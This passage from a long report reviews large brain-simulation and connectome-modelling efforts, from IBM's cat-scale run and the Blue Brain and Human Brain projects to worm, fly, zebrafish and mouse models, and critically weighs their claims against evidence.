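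5. Each processor looks up which of its neurons receive input from the neurons on the lists, and passes the spikes on. Synapses between excitatory neurons become stronger or weaker depending on the timing of spikes on either side. Then the processors return to step 3.

At 40 minutes per simulated second, one 1.5-millisecond cycle takes 3.6 seconds. Much of the difficulty is in finding each spike's target neurons. A neuron with 6,000 targets scattered at random can reach at most 7% of the 82,944 processors, so most of the spikes a processor receives have no target there. Kunkel and colleagues' main advance was a more compact way of storing connections for this situation, which cut memory use to less than a third on about 100,000 cores.

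Golosio and colleagues, some of them from the Jülich research centre in Germany, adapted the procedure for GPUs. Each GPU keeps a stand-in for every outside neuron that sends it spikes, so the sending GPU only has to transmit the stand-in's position in a list. Both GPUs build the same list without exchanging messages, because their random-number generators start from the same seed. For a model of the macaque's visual cortex, the new version cut the time to build the network from 686 seconds to 55.5.

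The largest network they ran is the one in the table, because the operator of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo did not allow larger runs. To find out how much memory a bigger network would need, they had four GPUs build their shares of it as though the rest existed, and measured the memory used. They concluded that JUPITER, Jülich's exascale supercomputer ($10^{18}$ operations per second), could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of the human cortex. This was still a projection when the paper appeared in December 2025, and it is unclear whether the full run has taken place since.

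### The dispute over IBM's cat

IBM announced its cat-scale simulation on 18 November 2009, and the next day the paper describing it won the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing. On 23 November Henry Markram, who led the competing Blue Brain Project, sent an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson, and copied reporters. *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* (Burt, 2009) quotes him as calling the model "light years away from a cat brain" and less complex than an ant's brain.

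Markram complained that IBM's point neurons had no branches or detailed ion channels, so they left out nearly everything that a real neuron contains. He also said the run was no technical achievement, since anyone with a big enough computer could simulate a billion interacting points, and he accused IBM of deceiving the public by linking the result to a cat.

IBM had already conceded much of the first complaint on the day of the announcement, when Modha wrote that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat" and that neuroscience could not yet provide a recipe for wiring up a cognitive system. The team wanted a tool for studying how activity spreads through large networks and for designing chips. The level of detail a simulation needs is an open question, and neither project had evidence that could settle whether the missing branches matter for thought.

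The second complaint looks wrong, because large runs clearly took more than buying a large machine. In a copy of the letter posted online by jbenet (2012), Markram lists NEST among the existing programs that he says could do the same job. NEST's developers passed the size of IBM's network only in 2013, after they redesigned how the program stores connections and ran it on a computer with several times the memory. NEST did have a harder task, since it allows any neuron to connect to any other, while IBM saved memory by using a regular, modular wiring scheme. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), Ben Chandler, a doctoral student on a rival team in the same DARPA programme, doubted that other simulators could handle 147,000 processors. He was impressed that IBM had spread the work across them with a deviation of only 0.3%.

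On the third complaint, Markram was right that many people misunderstood the result. MyJoyOnline reports that many writers took it to mean that IBM's computers could "simulate the thinking power" of a cat. Modha seems to have tried to prevent this. IEEE Spectrum says he corrected every journalist who interviewed him, insisting that it was a cat-scale simulation and not a cat brain. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes him as saying, before the announcement, that it was "not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function". Still, "cat-scale" is easy to misread, and IBM encouraged the misreading by announcing "near real-time" simulation and a long-term goal of "mammalian-scale intelligence".

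Some of the same criticism applied to Markram's own project, Blue Brain. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, credits Blue Brain with much more realistic neurons but objects that it had no clear criterion for success. The project also had no map of cortical connections, so its builders assumed that synapses form with some probability wherever the branches of two neurons touch. Experiments had already found violations of that rule. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* judged that both teams' simulations resembled sleep rhythms or epilepsy far more than the behaviour of a cat. Neither team's simulations had sensory input or any way to move a body.

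### What the networks did

None of the five networks in the table performed a task in its large-scale run. IBM's 2009 network came closest. The team fed it a pattern shaped like the IBM logo and watched the activity travel from one group of neurons to the next, but Modha pointed out that the network was not learning the logo. In a blog post also titled *10¹⁴*, Modha (2012) lists real tasks that his group had carried out with the simulator used for the 2012 run, including character recognition and robot navigation, but does not give the size of the networks involved. Success with a small network on the same software would not show whether the network of 530 billion neurons could perform such tasks.

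The 2009 network and the K computer network both had synapses that changed with activity, but neither network had anything to learn. The K computer's neurons received random spikes for one simulated second, and nobody then tested whether the network responded differently to anything. Including a plasticity rule in a benchmark shows that a computer can handle the extra load, but not that the rule would produce memories or skills. The simulated mouse cortex shown in the Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* is at rest, and it lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input.

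Comparisons with real brains also provide little evidence. Modha wrote that activity spread through the 2009 network in a pattern "remarkably similar" to that in experiments, and that the network sometimes alternated between active and quiet periods, as brains do in sleep. This is some reason to think the model resembles cortex in its broad dynamics, but it is weak evidence that the wiring is right, because very different networks can produce similar waves and rhythms. The K computer team did not attempt such a comparison, and stated that gaining insight into the brain was not the purpose of the work. Golosio and colleagues compared the spikes in their macaque model with those from an earlier version of their own software, so a match shows only that the new code computes the same thing as the old code.

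The macaque model is a better example of what a large simulation can contribute. It has 4.13 million neurons, about one four-hundredth as many as the simulation on the K computer, and represents one square millimetre of each of 32 areas of visual cortex. It was built to reproduce the resting activity of a lightly anaesthetised monkey, so researchers can compare the result with recordings. *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics* describes runs of up to 100 seconds of biological time, 200 times longer than IBM's runs of 2012. Each simulated second took about 12 minutes on the supercomputer JUQUEEN, while Golosio and colleagues needed about 15 seconds on 32 GPUs. Faster hardware and software have therefore helped most visibly with a model of modest size, because researchers can now repeat long runs with different settings.

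### The argument from neuron count

A good scientific argument for large networks comes largely from Markus Diesmann, who led the K computer run. Kunkel and colleagues, including Diesmann, explain that a cortical neuron receives only about half of its input from the tissue around it. A model of one small patch has to replace the other half with random or constant input, so it can't account for its own activity. Many cognitive tasks also depend on several brain areas working together, which a model of one area can't show. In *Continuous benchmarking* (2026), Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues, again including Diesmann, maintain that some scientific questions depend critically on the size of the system under study.

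This seems right, but it only shows that small networks are missing something. A larger network supplies the missing input in a useful form only if its long-range connections resemble those of a brain. The K computer network had random connections throughout, and it still needed outside input to stay active. The parameters that Kunkel and colleagues list imply that each neuron in the largest version, which had 1.86 billion neurons, received about 13,500 random excitatory spikes a second from outside the network and about 21,600 from other neurons in it. Nearly 40% of the excitation was therefore noise added by the programmers.

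Arkhipov gave a similar caution about the mouse cortex, telling GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or inaccurate. He said biologically realistic simulations would need much more experimental data and model building. When he claims that a monkey brain is within reach, he means that a computer could run the equations.

Human-scale simulations would suggest that general AI is near only if ability came with the number of neurons, and IBM's 2012 run is a counterexample. Its network had six times as many neurons as a person but showed no sign of intelligence. If neuron count were enough, at least some sign should have appeared, even in half-second runs. The network also had about as many synapses as a human brain, but that is no better reason to expect intelligence, because the connections were mostly drawn at random. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues had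 about one four-millionth as many neurons, yet its predictions held up in living flies because its connections came from a real fly.

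## Testing brain models against real worms, flies, fish and mice

When researchers build a model from a real animal's neural connections, they can check it against that animal neuron by neuron. They have done this most thoroughly in worms and flies, whose nervous systems are small enough to map completely.

### Worms

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons, and its connectome has been available since 1986. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, mapping it took 15 years, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand on printed micrographs. The map contains about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that carry current directly from one cell to the next. It combines tissue from several worms, which matters because as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age.

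Having the map did not lead quickly to a working model. OpenWorm, an open-science project launched in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal, from ion channels to movement. Electrical recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project had to infer the rest from other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the simulated neurons drive the body but receive no feedback from it. The model can crawl, but it does not yet follow chemical trails, seek out a preferred temperature or learn, all of which real worms do.

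BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, adds the missing feedback. Its 136 neurons are compartment models with 14 types of ion channel, and they control a simulated body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards a chemical source much as a real one does. The team checked five of the neuron models against electrical recordings and set the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They used an optimiser to find synapse values that reproduce recorded brain activity. The model's close match to the correlations in such recordings therefore mostly reflects this fitting, and is weak evidence that the model would predict anything new. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, well short of a digital twin of the worm's nervous system.

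In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether wiring predicts activity. They used light to switch on one neuron at a time in 113 live worms and recorded how other neurons in the head responded over the next 30 seconds. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then stimulated the same neurons in a model based on the connectome.

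Neuron pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more strongly in the worms, but the agreement was otherwise poor. $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match, was below 0, so the model predicted the size of the responses less accurately than a single average for all pairs would have. Many neurons showed no reliable response to a neuron that synapses directly onto them. The agreement was still poor when the team fitted the strength and sign of every connection in the wiring diagram.

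This is partly because worm neurons also communicate outside synapses. They release neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. In mutants with a defect in this release, the wiring predicted responses somewhat better, and 53 neuron pairs that respond in normal worms did not. The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing connections, yet it triggers responses in three types of neuron that the wiring model predicted would not respond.

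The result calls for some caution because the worms were immobilised, and the genetic changes that made the experiment possible also made them sluggish. The wiring model relies on assumed time constants, which may be wrong, but the measurements alone show that many directly connected pairs fail to respond. It is less clear whether the finding applies to larger animals. Randi and colleagues point out that diffusion suits a tiny brain but might be too slow or weak in a mammal's. Later worm models still leave out signalling outside synapses. One of them, in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, produces groups of synchronised neurons that differ from the groups found in the measured map, although the model and the map don't include exactly the same neurons.

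Another option is to ignore the wiring and train a model on recordings. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on the neural activity of 284 worms and could predict that activity about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predicting roughly two minutes ahead (180 time steps of about 0.7 seconds) would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. These networks have no body and receive no sensory input, so they produce no behaviour.

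### A fly brain model with testable predictions

In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reports that people spent 33 person-years correcting the automatic tracing. He explains that the fly is a good subject for brain models because its wiring varies little between individuals and determines much of what its circuits do, whereas learning shapes more of a mammal's cortex.

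Shiu and colleagues used an earlier version of this map to build the model introduced at the start of the report.

1. They took 127,400 neurons from the map and counted the synapses from each neuron to every other.
2. They marked each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory, using software that predicts its transmitter from the microscope images.
3. They gave every neuron the integrate-and-fire settings listed earlier and chose the one free parameter, the effect of a single synapse, so that sugar-sensing neurons would activate MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the mouthparts.
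4. Starting from a completely silent brain, they made the sugar neurons fire at 10 to 200 spikes a second and listed every neuron that became active. At the highest rate there were 455.
5. They activated and silenced the most responsive neurons one at a time to see which ones could trigger MN9 and which ones it needed.
6. In live flies, they switched the corresponding cells on or off with light, or recorded their activity, and compared the results with the model.

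The team tested 164 predictions, and 91% agreed with the experiments. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy because many of the predictions come from the feeding screen described earlier. Only 14 of the screen's 106 cell types triggered the movement in real flies, so always predicting "no" would have been right 87% of the time, compared with about 95% for the model. The model's 10 correct picks are still far more than the one or two expected by chance. Without the screen, its accuracy was 84%, which is probably the fairer figure.

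Some of the model's successes were surprising. Researchers had thought taste neurons labelled Ir94e attract flies to food. The model predicted that they suppress feeding, but too weakly to overcome a strong sugar signal, and both predictions held. It also predicted that one group of touch neurons would fail to activate a grooming neuron despite making 78 synapses onto it, which someone reading the connectome would probably not have guessed. The predictions depend on the wiring. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real connection weights, but in only one of 100 runs after the team shuffled them.

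The model's errors also point to what it leaves out. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its mouthparts, probably by silencing another inhibitory neuron. The model doesn't reproduce this because all its neurons are silent at rest, so inhibiting one changes nothing. It also makes wrong predictions about a neuron called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides, the same kind of signal missing from the worm's wiring diagram.

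The model reproduces two reflexes, feeding and antennal grooming. It cannot learn because its synapses are fixed. It does generalise within its range, since one setting chosen for sugar also worked for water, bitter tastes and touch. Another team, Sapkal and colleagues, used it to identify neurons that regulate walking.

### Training the fly's visual system

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network of 64 types of visual neuron, wired according to the connectome, and let a learning algorithm choose the missing settings by training the network on a task that involves detecting motion. Shiu and colleagues mention that one model trained this way has 734 free parameters, while their own has one. The test was whether the trained network would respond like a fly's neurons, and Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that it matched recordings across dozens of experiments.

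Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the network, but training alone did not settle how the circuit works. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) reports that the cell type T4c prefers opposite directions of motion in two groups of these networks, yet the groups have almost the same average error on the task, 5.297 and 5.316. At most one group can be right about T4c, so recordings were still needed to check them.

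The network shows that wiring and training on one task can reveal a lot about how visual neurons respond. It learns only motion vision, only while its designers train it, and it has no behaviour of its own.

### Eon's embodied fly

In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the startup Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly that walks across sand, stops to clean itself and eats a piece of banana while points of light flicker in a picture of its brain. A couple of days later the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly", a claim that millions of people saw.

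Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), followed on 10 March. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory events from the virtual world to the brain model. It then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and moves the virtual body accordingly. Much of what viewers saw did not come from the connectome.

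| Part of the demonstration | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Signals to walk, turn, groom or feed | The model of Shiu and colleagues, wired from the connectome |
| Visual activity | The model of Lappalainen and colleagues, wired from the connectome and trained on a task |
| How strongly each event excites the sensory neurons | Values chosen by hand |
| How strongly descending neurons affect speed and turning | Values chosen by hand |
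| Leg movements in walking | Existing controllers, trained to imitate real flies |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan |

In Eon's demonstration, a neuron called oDN1 sets the simulated fly's forward speed, and two others, DNa01 and DNa02, set its direction. A trained controller then moves the six legs. A real fly does this with about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, and the demonstration includes none of them. Eon also calls the visual activity "somewhat 'decorative'", because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

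Neuroscientists objected strongly to the word "upload". Preserving Hope argues that a short script (if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise walk) could replace the brain model and the video would look much the same. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body which already knows how to walk can hide errors in the brain model, because it turns even badly timed signals into tidy steps. Some evidence for this comes from an experiment cited in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body through a decoder trained to imitate flies, and the body walked like a fly.

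Andregg replied that uploading comes in levels. Preserving Hope answers that the original model by Shiu and colleagues would then already have been a partial upload, as would any model with some real anatomy in it. This seems right, since an upload ordinarily means a copy of one particular animal. Nobody has compared Eon's fly with the fly whose brain was mapped. Carboncopies Foundation would want to see whether the simulated fly's internal activity matches a real fly's, for instance in the ring of neurons that acts as a compass, and whether it has the mapped fly's memories.

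Eon's own list of limits concedes most of the substance:

- The neurons are highly simplified, and learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.
- The interface uses a handful of descending neurons, while a fly has more than 1,000.
- The brain model can activate neurons involved in escape, but the body can't yet flee.
- A 15-millisecond step may be too slow for some behaviours.
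- The result does not prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

Some press accounts also attribute an accuracy figure to the embodied fly, though Eon's own account reports none. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the fly as walking and grooming "at 91% behavior accuracy". That figure is almost certainly the share of confirmed predictions from the 2024 study, which tested a brain model with no body. The two projects are easy to confuse because Philip Shiu, the study's first author, now works at Eon. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, when Eon made its claim it had released code for the brain model but not for the connection to the body, and it plans to emulate a mouse next.

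The loop is useful engineering because it lets researchers study how a brain model behaves when its actions change what it senses. But it provides only weak evidence about the brain model itself, mainly because Eon did not report what happens when the wiring is scrambled.

### Better controls, late in 2026

Newer maps include the nerve cord, so a model can follow signals from the senses to the neurons that move the legs. In September 2026, Google described one such map, of a male fly, in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). The map has more than 166,000 neurons, and within days people had connected it to video games, including *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded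 that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of a simulated fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said it was overtrained on one track and could not play others. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, so the fly's wiring may contribute little to the skill.

Minnick and colleagues ran a much more careful test in October 2026. They built a network of 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, kept all the published settings of the 2024 brain model and trained nothing. Before adding a body, they tested 15 pathways whose roles are known from experiments, using pass marks they had written down in advance. Seven passed, four worked only in part or under special conditions, and four failed. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input. The escape pathway failed at its last step because gap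 junctions help carry the signal in a real fly, and the wiring map doesn't include them. It worked once the team added a connection by hand.

The team then put the network in the NeuroMechFly body and had it search for 32 odour sources in nine walled arenas. The simulated flies reached 95% of them. After a random rewiring that kept each neuron's number of connections and their signs, they reached 18%, and a random walk reached 7%. This comparison, which Eon's demonstration lacked, shows that the real wiring contributes something.

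That contribution is smaller than one might infer from the 95%. A rule the team wrote compares the odour on the left and right and calculates the turn. The connectome supplies one number, which determines whether the fly turns towards the odour or away, and how sharply. That number comes from the mushroom body, a region involved in learning about smells. When the team removed the mushroom body and held the number constant, the fly reached all three sources in a simpler arena in every run. So the real wiring carries the odour signal to the correct output neurons, but the experiment doesn't show that the wiring can calculate where the fly should go. The body model supplies the gait, although the leg neurons adjust the size of each leg's steps.

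The network could also learn, in a limited sense. The team added a rule that weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body when a punishment signal arrives. All 20 simulated flies approached the odour before training and none reached it afterwards. But punishment without any odour had the same effect, so the flies had not learned to connect the two. In the model, about two-thirds of the mushroom body's main cells, the Kenyon cells, fire even when there is no odour, while in real flies only 5 to 10% respond to a given one. When the team cut the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength, most Kenyon cells stopped firing without an odour. Training with the odour and punishment together then stopped the flies approaching, while punishment alone did not. This is a real advance on fixed synapses, but the researchers supplied the learning rule, the punishment signal and the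 correction, and the flies learned only to reverse one response.

Liu raised a wider problem with such comparisons in November 2026. Modellers often adjust the settings that a connectome does not specify until the real wiring works, then use the same settings for the shuffled version, which gives the real wiring an unfair advantage. Liu compared real and shuffled wiring in three fly circuits with shared settings, with settings tuned separately for each wiring, and with separate tuning restricted to values consistent with measurements from flies.

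Two claims held under all three conditions: keeping reward and punishment signals separate improves learning, and the ring-shaped wiring of the fly's compass is necessary for a stable sense of direction. A claim about the output wiring of the Kenyon cells failed, because the real wiring beat a shuffled version by 0.09 in retention accuracy under the first two conditions but lost by 0.09 under the third. With the mix of active cells that imaging suggests, the model with real wiring did not learn. Liu takes this as a fault in the model, since real flies do learn.

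The navigation result is open to a milder version of the same criticism. Minnick and colleagues used one set of parameters for both wirings, and Shiu and colleagues had originally chosen one of them, synapse strength, to make a real feeding circuit work. The resulting bias toward the real wiring is probably modest, because that choice had nothing to do with navigation and was based on a different fly. Tuning the rewired network separately would show whether the bias affects the result.

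*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) takes a different approach, using the connectome as the structure of a trainable controller. Training can produce much better movement, but it also makes it hard to tell how much of the skill came from the original wiring.

### Fish

A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent brain, so microscopes can record most of it at once. No complete, corrected connectome existed as of 2025 (Zanichelli et al., 2025), so fish models have relied far more on recorded activity than on wiring. Their main test is ZAPBench (Lueckmann et al., 2025), a benchmark containing two hours of recordings of about 70,000 neurons in one fish, which watched moving patterns and flashes in nine conditions. The fish's head was fixed in place, but its attempts to swim changed what it saw. A model receives a stretch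 of the recording and has to predict what the neurons will do next.

Immer and colleagues (2025) treated this as video prediction. Their network predicts the next frames directly from the raw three-dimensional images, without first identifying individual neurons. It beat models that use a separate trace for each neuron when given a short stretch of past activity, and did about as well as they did when given a longer one. In the one condition that the team left out of training entirely, it generalised better to the next frame than to later frames. Pre-training on two other fish did not help, so there is no sign yet that the network learned anything general about zebrafish brains.

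A network can predict activity well and still be wrong about what would happen if an experimenter silenced a neuron, so a good score on ZAPBench would not make a model an emulation. The recordings capture about one image per second, which is too slow to show individual spikes. Immer's model has no body or simulated senses, so it does not simulate behaviour.

Two smaller models come closer to testing how a fish works. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of one fish and built a simple linear model from their connections. It correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. Liu and colleagues (2024) built simZFish, which reproduces the reflex that lets a fish hold its place in a current by watching the scene move past. They fitted its network to recordings from real fish and ran it in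 a swimming robot, which could hold its position in moving water by sight alone. Real larvae can learn to associate a light or a place with an electric shock, but none of these models learns from experience after fitting.

Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome of the ZAPBench fish about a year after their report. With it, researchers could test whether knowing an animal's wiring improves predictions for that same animal, which they can't test directly with the worm or fly data.

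### Mice

The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex from the MICrONS project. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and makes up about 0.2% of the brain. Software found the synapses, and people have corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of the neurons. The project is valuable because its researchers had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse watched videos.

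The accompanying model of visual cortex, described in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), is a network fitted to recordings from several mice to predict how each neuron responds to natural videos. It then needed only a little data from a new mouse to predict that animal's responses, and it also worked for kinds of images absent from its training, such as noise patterns. It generalised better than any other model in this section; transfer between fish, for example, failed. The network's description of each neuron also helped to predict the cell's anatomical type and connections in the MICrONS map.

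The network succeeds without copying the cortex. It was trained on the mice's responses and did not take its structure from the wiring diagram, so by the definitions used here it is a simulation. It predicts how neurons react to a video, but it doesn't decide what a mouse should do next or learn from what it sees the way a mouse does. Extending it to the rest of the brain would need recordings that nobody has, since current methods reach only about 1% of a mouse's neurons. The next mapping projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, about 2 to 3% of a mouse brain.

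## The Blue Brain Project, the Human Brain Project and what followed

Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a mammal's brain, so a simulation of one needs another source for its connections. Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project, which ran from 2005 to the end of 2024, used rules to generate them. According to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, Markram argued to the Swiss research authorities that a team could model a whole brain without first knowing all its wiring.

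### How Blue Brain filled in the gaps

The project took ten years to publish its first full reconstruction. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) modelled 0.29 cubic millimetres of the cortex that processes touch in a young rat.

1. They sorted recorded and traced cells into 55 shapes, and into 207 combinations of shape and electrical behaviour. Then they placed about 31,000 digital neurons of these types in the volume.
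2. Software looked for every place where the axon of one neuron came close to a dendrite of another. *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* describes these contacts as the starting point for the wiring.
3. The software then thinned out the contacts to agree with two kinds of measurement: how densely boutons (the swellings where an axon forms synapses) occur along real axons, and how many synapses usually join a pair of connected cells.

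This left about 8 million connections made of 37 million synapses. Each neuron sends signals to about 260 others in the volume, with four or five synapses per connection, and fewer than 1% of the possible pairs are connected. The thinning step partly answers Seung's objection that real neurons do not connect wherever they touch, because it corrects the number of synapses. But which neurons can connect still depends on how close they are.

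Simulations of the tissue reproduced a range of laboratory results "without parameter tuning", according to Markram and colleagues, which counts in the model's favour. The network also switched sharply between synchronous and asynchronous firing, depending on physiological conditions. All these tests examined the electrical behaviour of a patch of tissue that had no task to perform. Later work also studied the model's wiring. *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link* compared it with random networks of the same size and connection probability. Any pattern found this way can be attributed only to the model's wiring rules until someone also finds it in real tissue.

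The project's largest cortex model appeared in a journal only after the project had closed. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes 4.2 million neurons in eight neighbouring areas of rat cortex, joined by 13.2 billion synapses. That is about 140 times as many neurons as in the 2015 model, but only about 2% of those in a rat brain, assuming a rat has three times as many neurons as a mouse.

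Their method deals well with the earlier problem that many different settings can produce the same activity. Once the team had set a value from measurements at one level, such as the strength of a single synapse, they never changed it to improve the behaviour of the whole network. This left ten adjustable numbers. Nine set the strength of input from the missing rest of the brain to different groups of cells, and one set how noisy that input was. With a single choice of these numbers, the model reproduced five published experiments on rodents. The team had used two of those experiments for calibration, which leaves three as tests.

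The MICrONS map of mouse cortex showed that some types of inhibitory neuron mostly contact the region around a cell's body, while others mostly contact other inhibitory cells. Isbister and colleagues built a second version of their model's wiring with these preferences. In this version, inhibitory cells received more inhibition and needed more outside input to fire at realistic rates. Responses to a stimulus grew in the upper layers of the cortex and shrank in the deeper ones. The rules originally used to fill in the wiring had therefore missed preferences that change how the network behaves, and this was discovered only because other people had mapped real tissue. There may well be more such preferences in the parts of the brain that nobody has mapped. The team also had to borrow data across species, ages and cortical areas, for example from mice for a model of a rat.

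### "Mission accomplished"

The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defined success in 2024 as overcoming most of the major obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically. The project also aimed to deliver a reference model of the whole mouse brain based on what scientists "know and can infer today". The Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* reports that it modelled a total of 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses.

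The closing statement on the Blue Brain Project's website lists nine achievements, including algorithms that place neurons in each brain region, grow their branches and connect them. All nine are ways of building or running a model, and none comes close to the original goal of retracing how intelligence arises. The project also left about 18 million lines of code and around 300 papers, and since 2025 a non-profit foundation has offered its tools as virtual laboratories. Schons concludes that Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but understates the shortfall by saying that several of its original goals "proved harder to reach than expected".

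### The Human Brain Project and the open letter

Markram had publicly promised a simulated human brain within ten years, and by 2013 he had persuaded the European Union to back a much larger programme, the Human Brain Project, which started that October. Research Professional News' *The successes and setbacks of the Human Brain Project* gives its launch budget as €1 billion. The official final evaluation, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), puts the EU's eventual contribution at €607 million. The grant proposal promised to provide a shared computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The project's Brain Simulation Platform was to combine data into models at several levels of detail, starting with the mouse and working up to the human brain.

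In July 2014, several hundred neuroscientists signed a letter asking the European Commission for a review of the Human Brain Project's science and governance, and for an independent steering committee. Grant's *Human Brain Project Reviewed* reports that more than 250 threatened a boycott. The 19 experts who reviewed the project's first year for the Commission shared some of the neuroscientists' concerns. According to Horizon 2020 Projects' *Commission introduces changes to HBP*, the experts also called the project "very challenging and ambitious" and expected its tools to change how neuroscientists work.

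In March 2015, a mediation committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project recommended fewer goals, all concrete and achievable in the time available. It also recommended adding cognitive and systems neuroscience, which study what the brain does as well as what it consists of, and opening part of the budget to outside groups. The committee told the consortium to communicate its mission "clearly and faithfully", which reads like a rebuke for overselling.

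The consortium accepted all this and changed its leadership. Katrin Amunts, a brain anatomist at Jülich, later became director. The work shifted from building a brain up from its cells towards a mixture of models at different scales, cognitive research and shared infrastructure. Pipa and colleagues say the early quarrel still divided the field to some extent when the project ended.

### Aims and results

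The table sets the main aims of both programmes against what they delivered.

| Original aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Blue Brain: rebuild a column of about 10,000 neurons from rat cortex | Exceeded, with 31,000 neurons in 2015 and 4.2 million in the later model |
| Blue Brain: a whole-brain model for retracing how intelligence arises | A partly inferred model of the mouse brain, with no intelligence to retrace |
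| Human Brain Project: shared computing infrastructure | Achieved, as EBRAINS |
| Human Brain Project: models at many levels, from mouse to human | Partly achieved; cell-level models cover pieces of brain, and models of whole human brains work with regions |
| Human Brain Project: mathematical principles linking the brain's levels | Many separate models and learning rules, but no overall theory |
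| Human Brain Project: services for sharing patient data | Built, but the main platform has seen limited use |
| Human Brain Project: machines that learn as a brain does | Open access to two neuromorphic systems, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, and research on learning rules |
| Human Brain Project: robots with "human-like" brains | A simulation platform and a few demonstrations |
| Human Brain Project: emulation of the brain's computational capabilities | Not achieved |

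The last row matters most for general AI. In the official evaluation, Pipa and colleagues write that the project's whole-brain models "currently lack the capacity to represent functionally meaningful processes such as cognition". They also note that the original proposal did not mention AI, which the project added later. They found the resulting AI work scientifically good but fragmented, with little direct effect on applications. In one of the more capable demonstrations, a simulated robot hand learned to manipulate objects. Its network borrowed its layout from the brain, but the skill came from training and covered one kind of task.

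### What the money left behind

The best-known scientific product is an atlas. Anatomists cut donated brains into sections 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies and imaged each section. Because they used several brains, the atlas can give the probability that a point belongs to a particular area. It contains more than 200 of these probability maps, along with BigBrain, a reconstruction of one person's brain at nearly cellular resolution. The atlas shows where areas and cells lie but not which neurons connect to which, so it is not a connectome.

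The EBRAINS infrastructure gives researchers access to the atlases, more than 1,000 datasets, about 160 software tools and time on supercomputers. It had 8,475 users at around 1,500 institutions in September 2023 and has since passed 10,000 users. Pipa and colleagues caution that the counts may include people who logged in only once. The EU granted another €38 million to develop EBRAINS until 2026.

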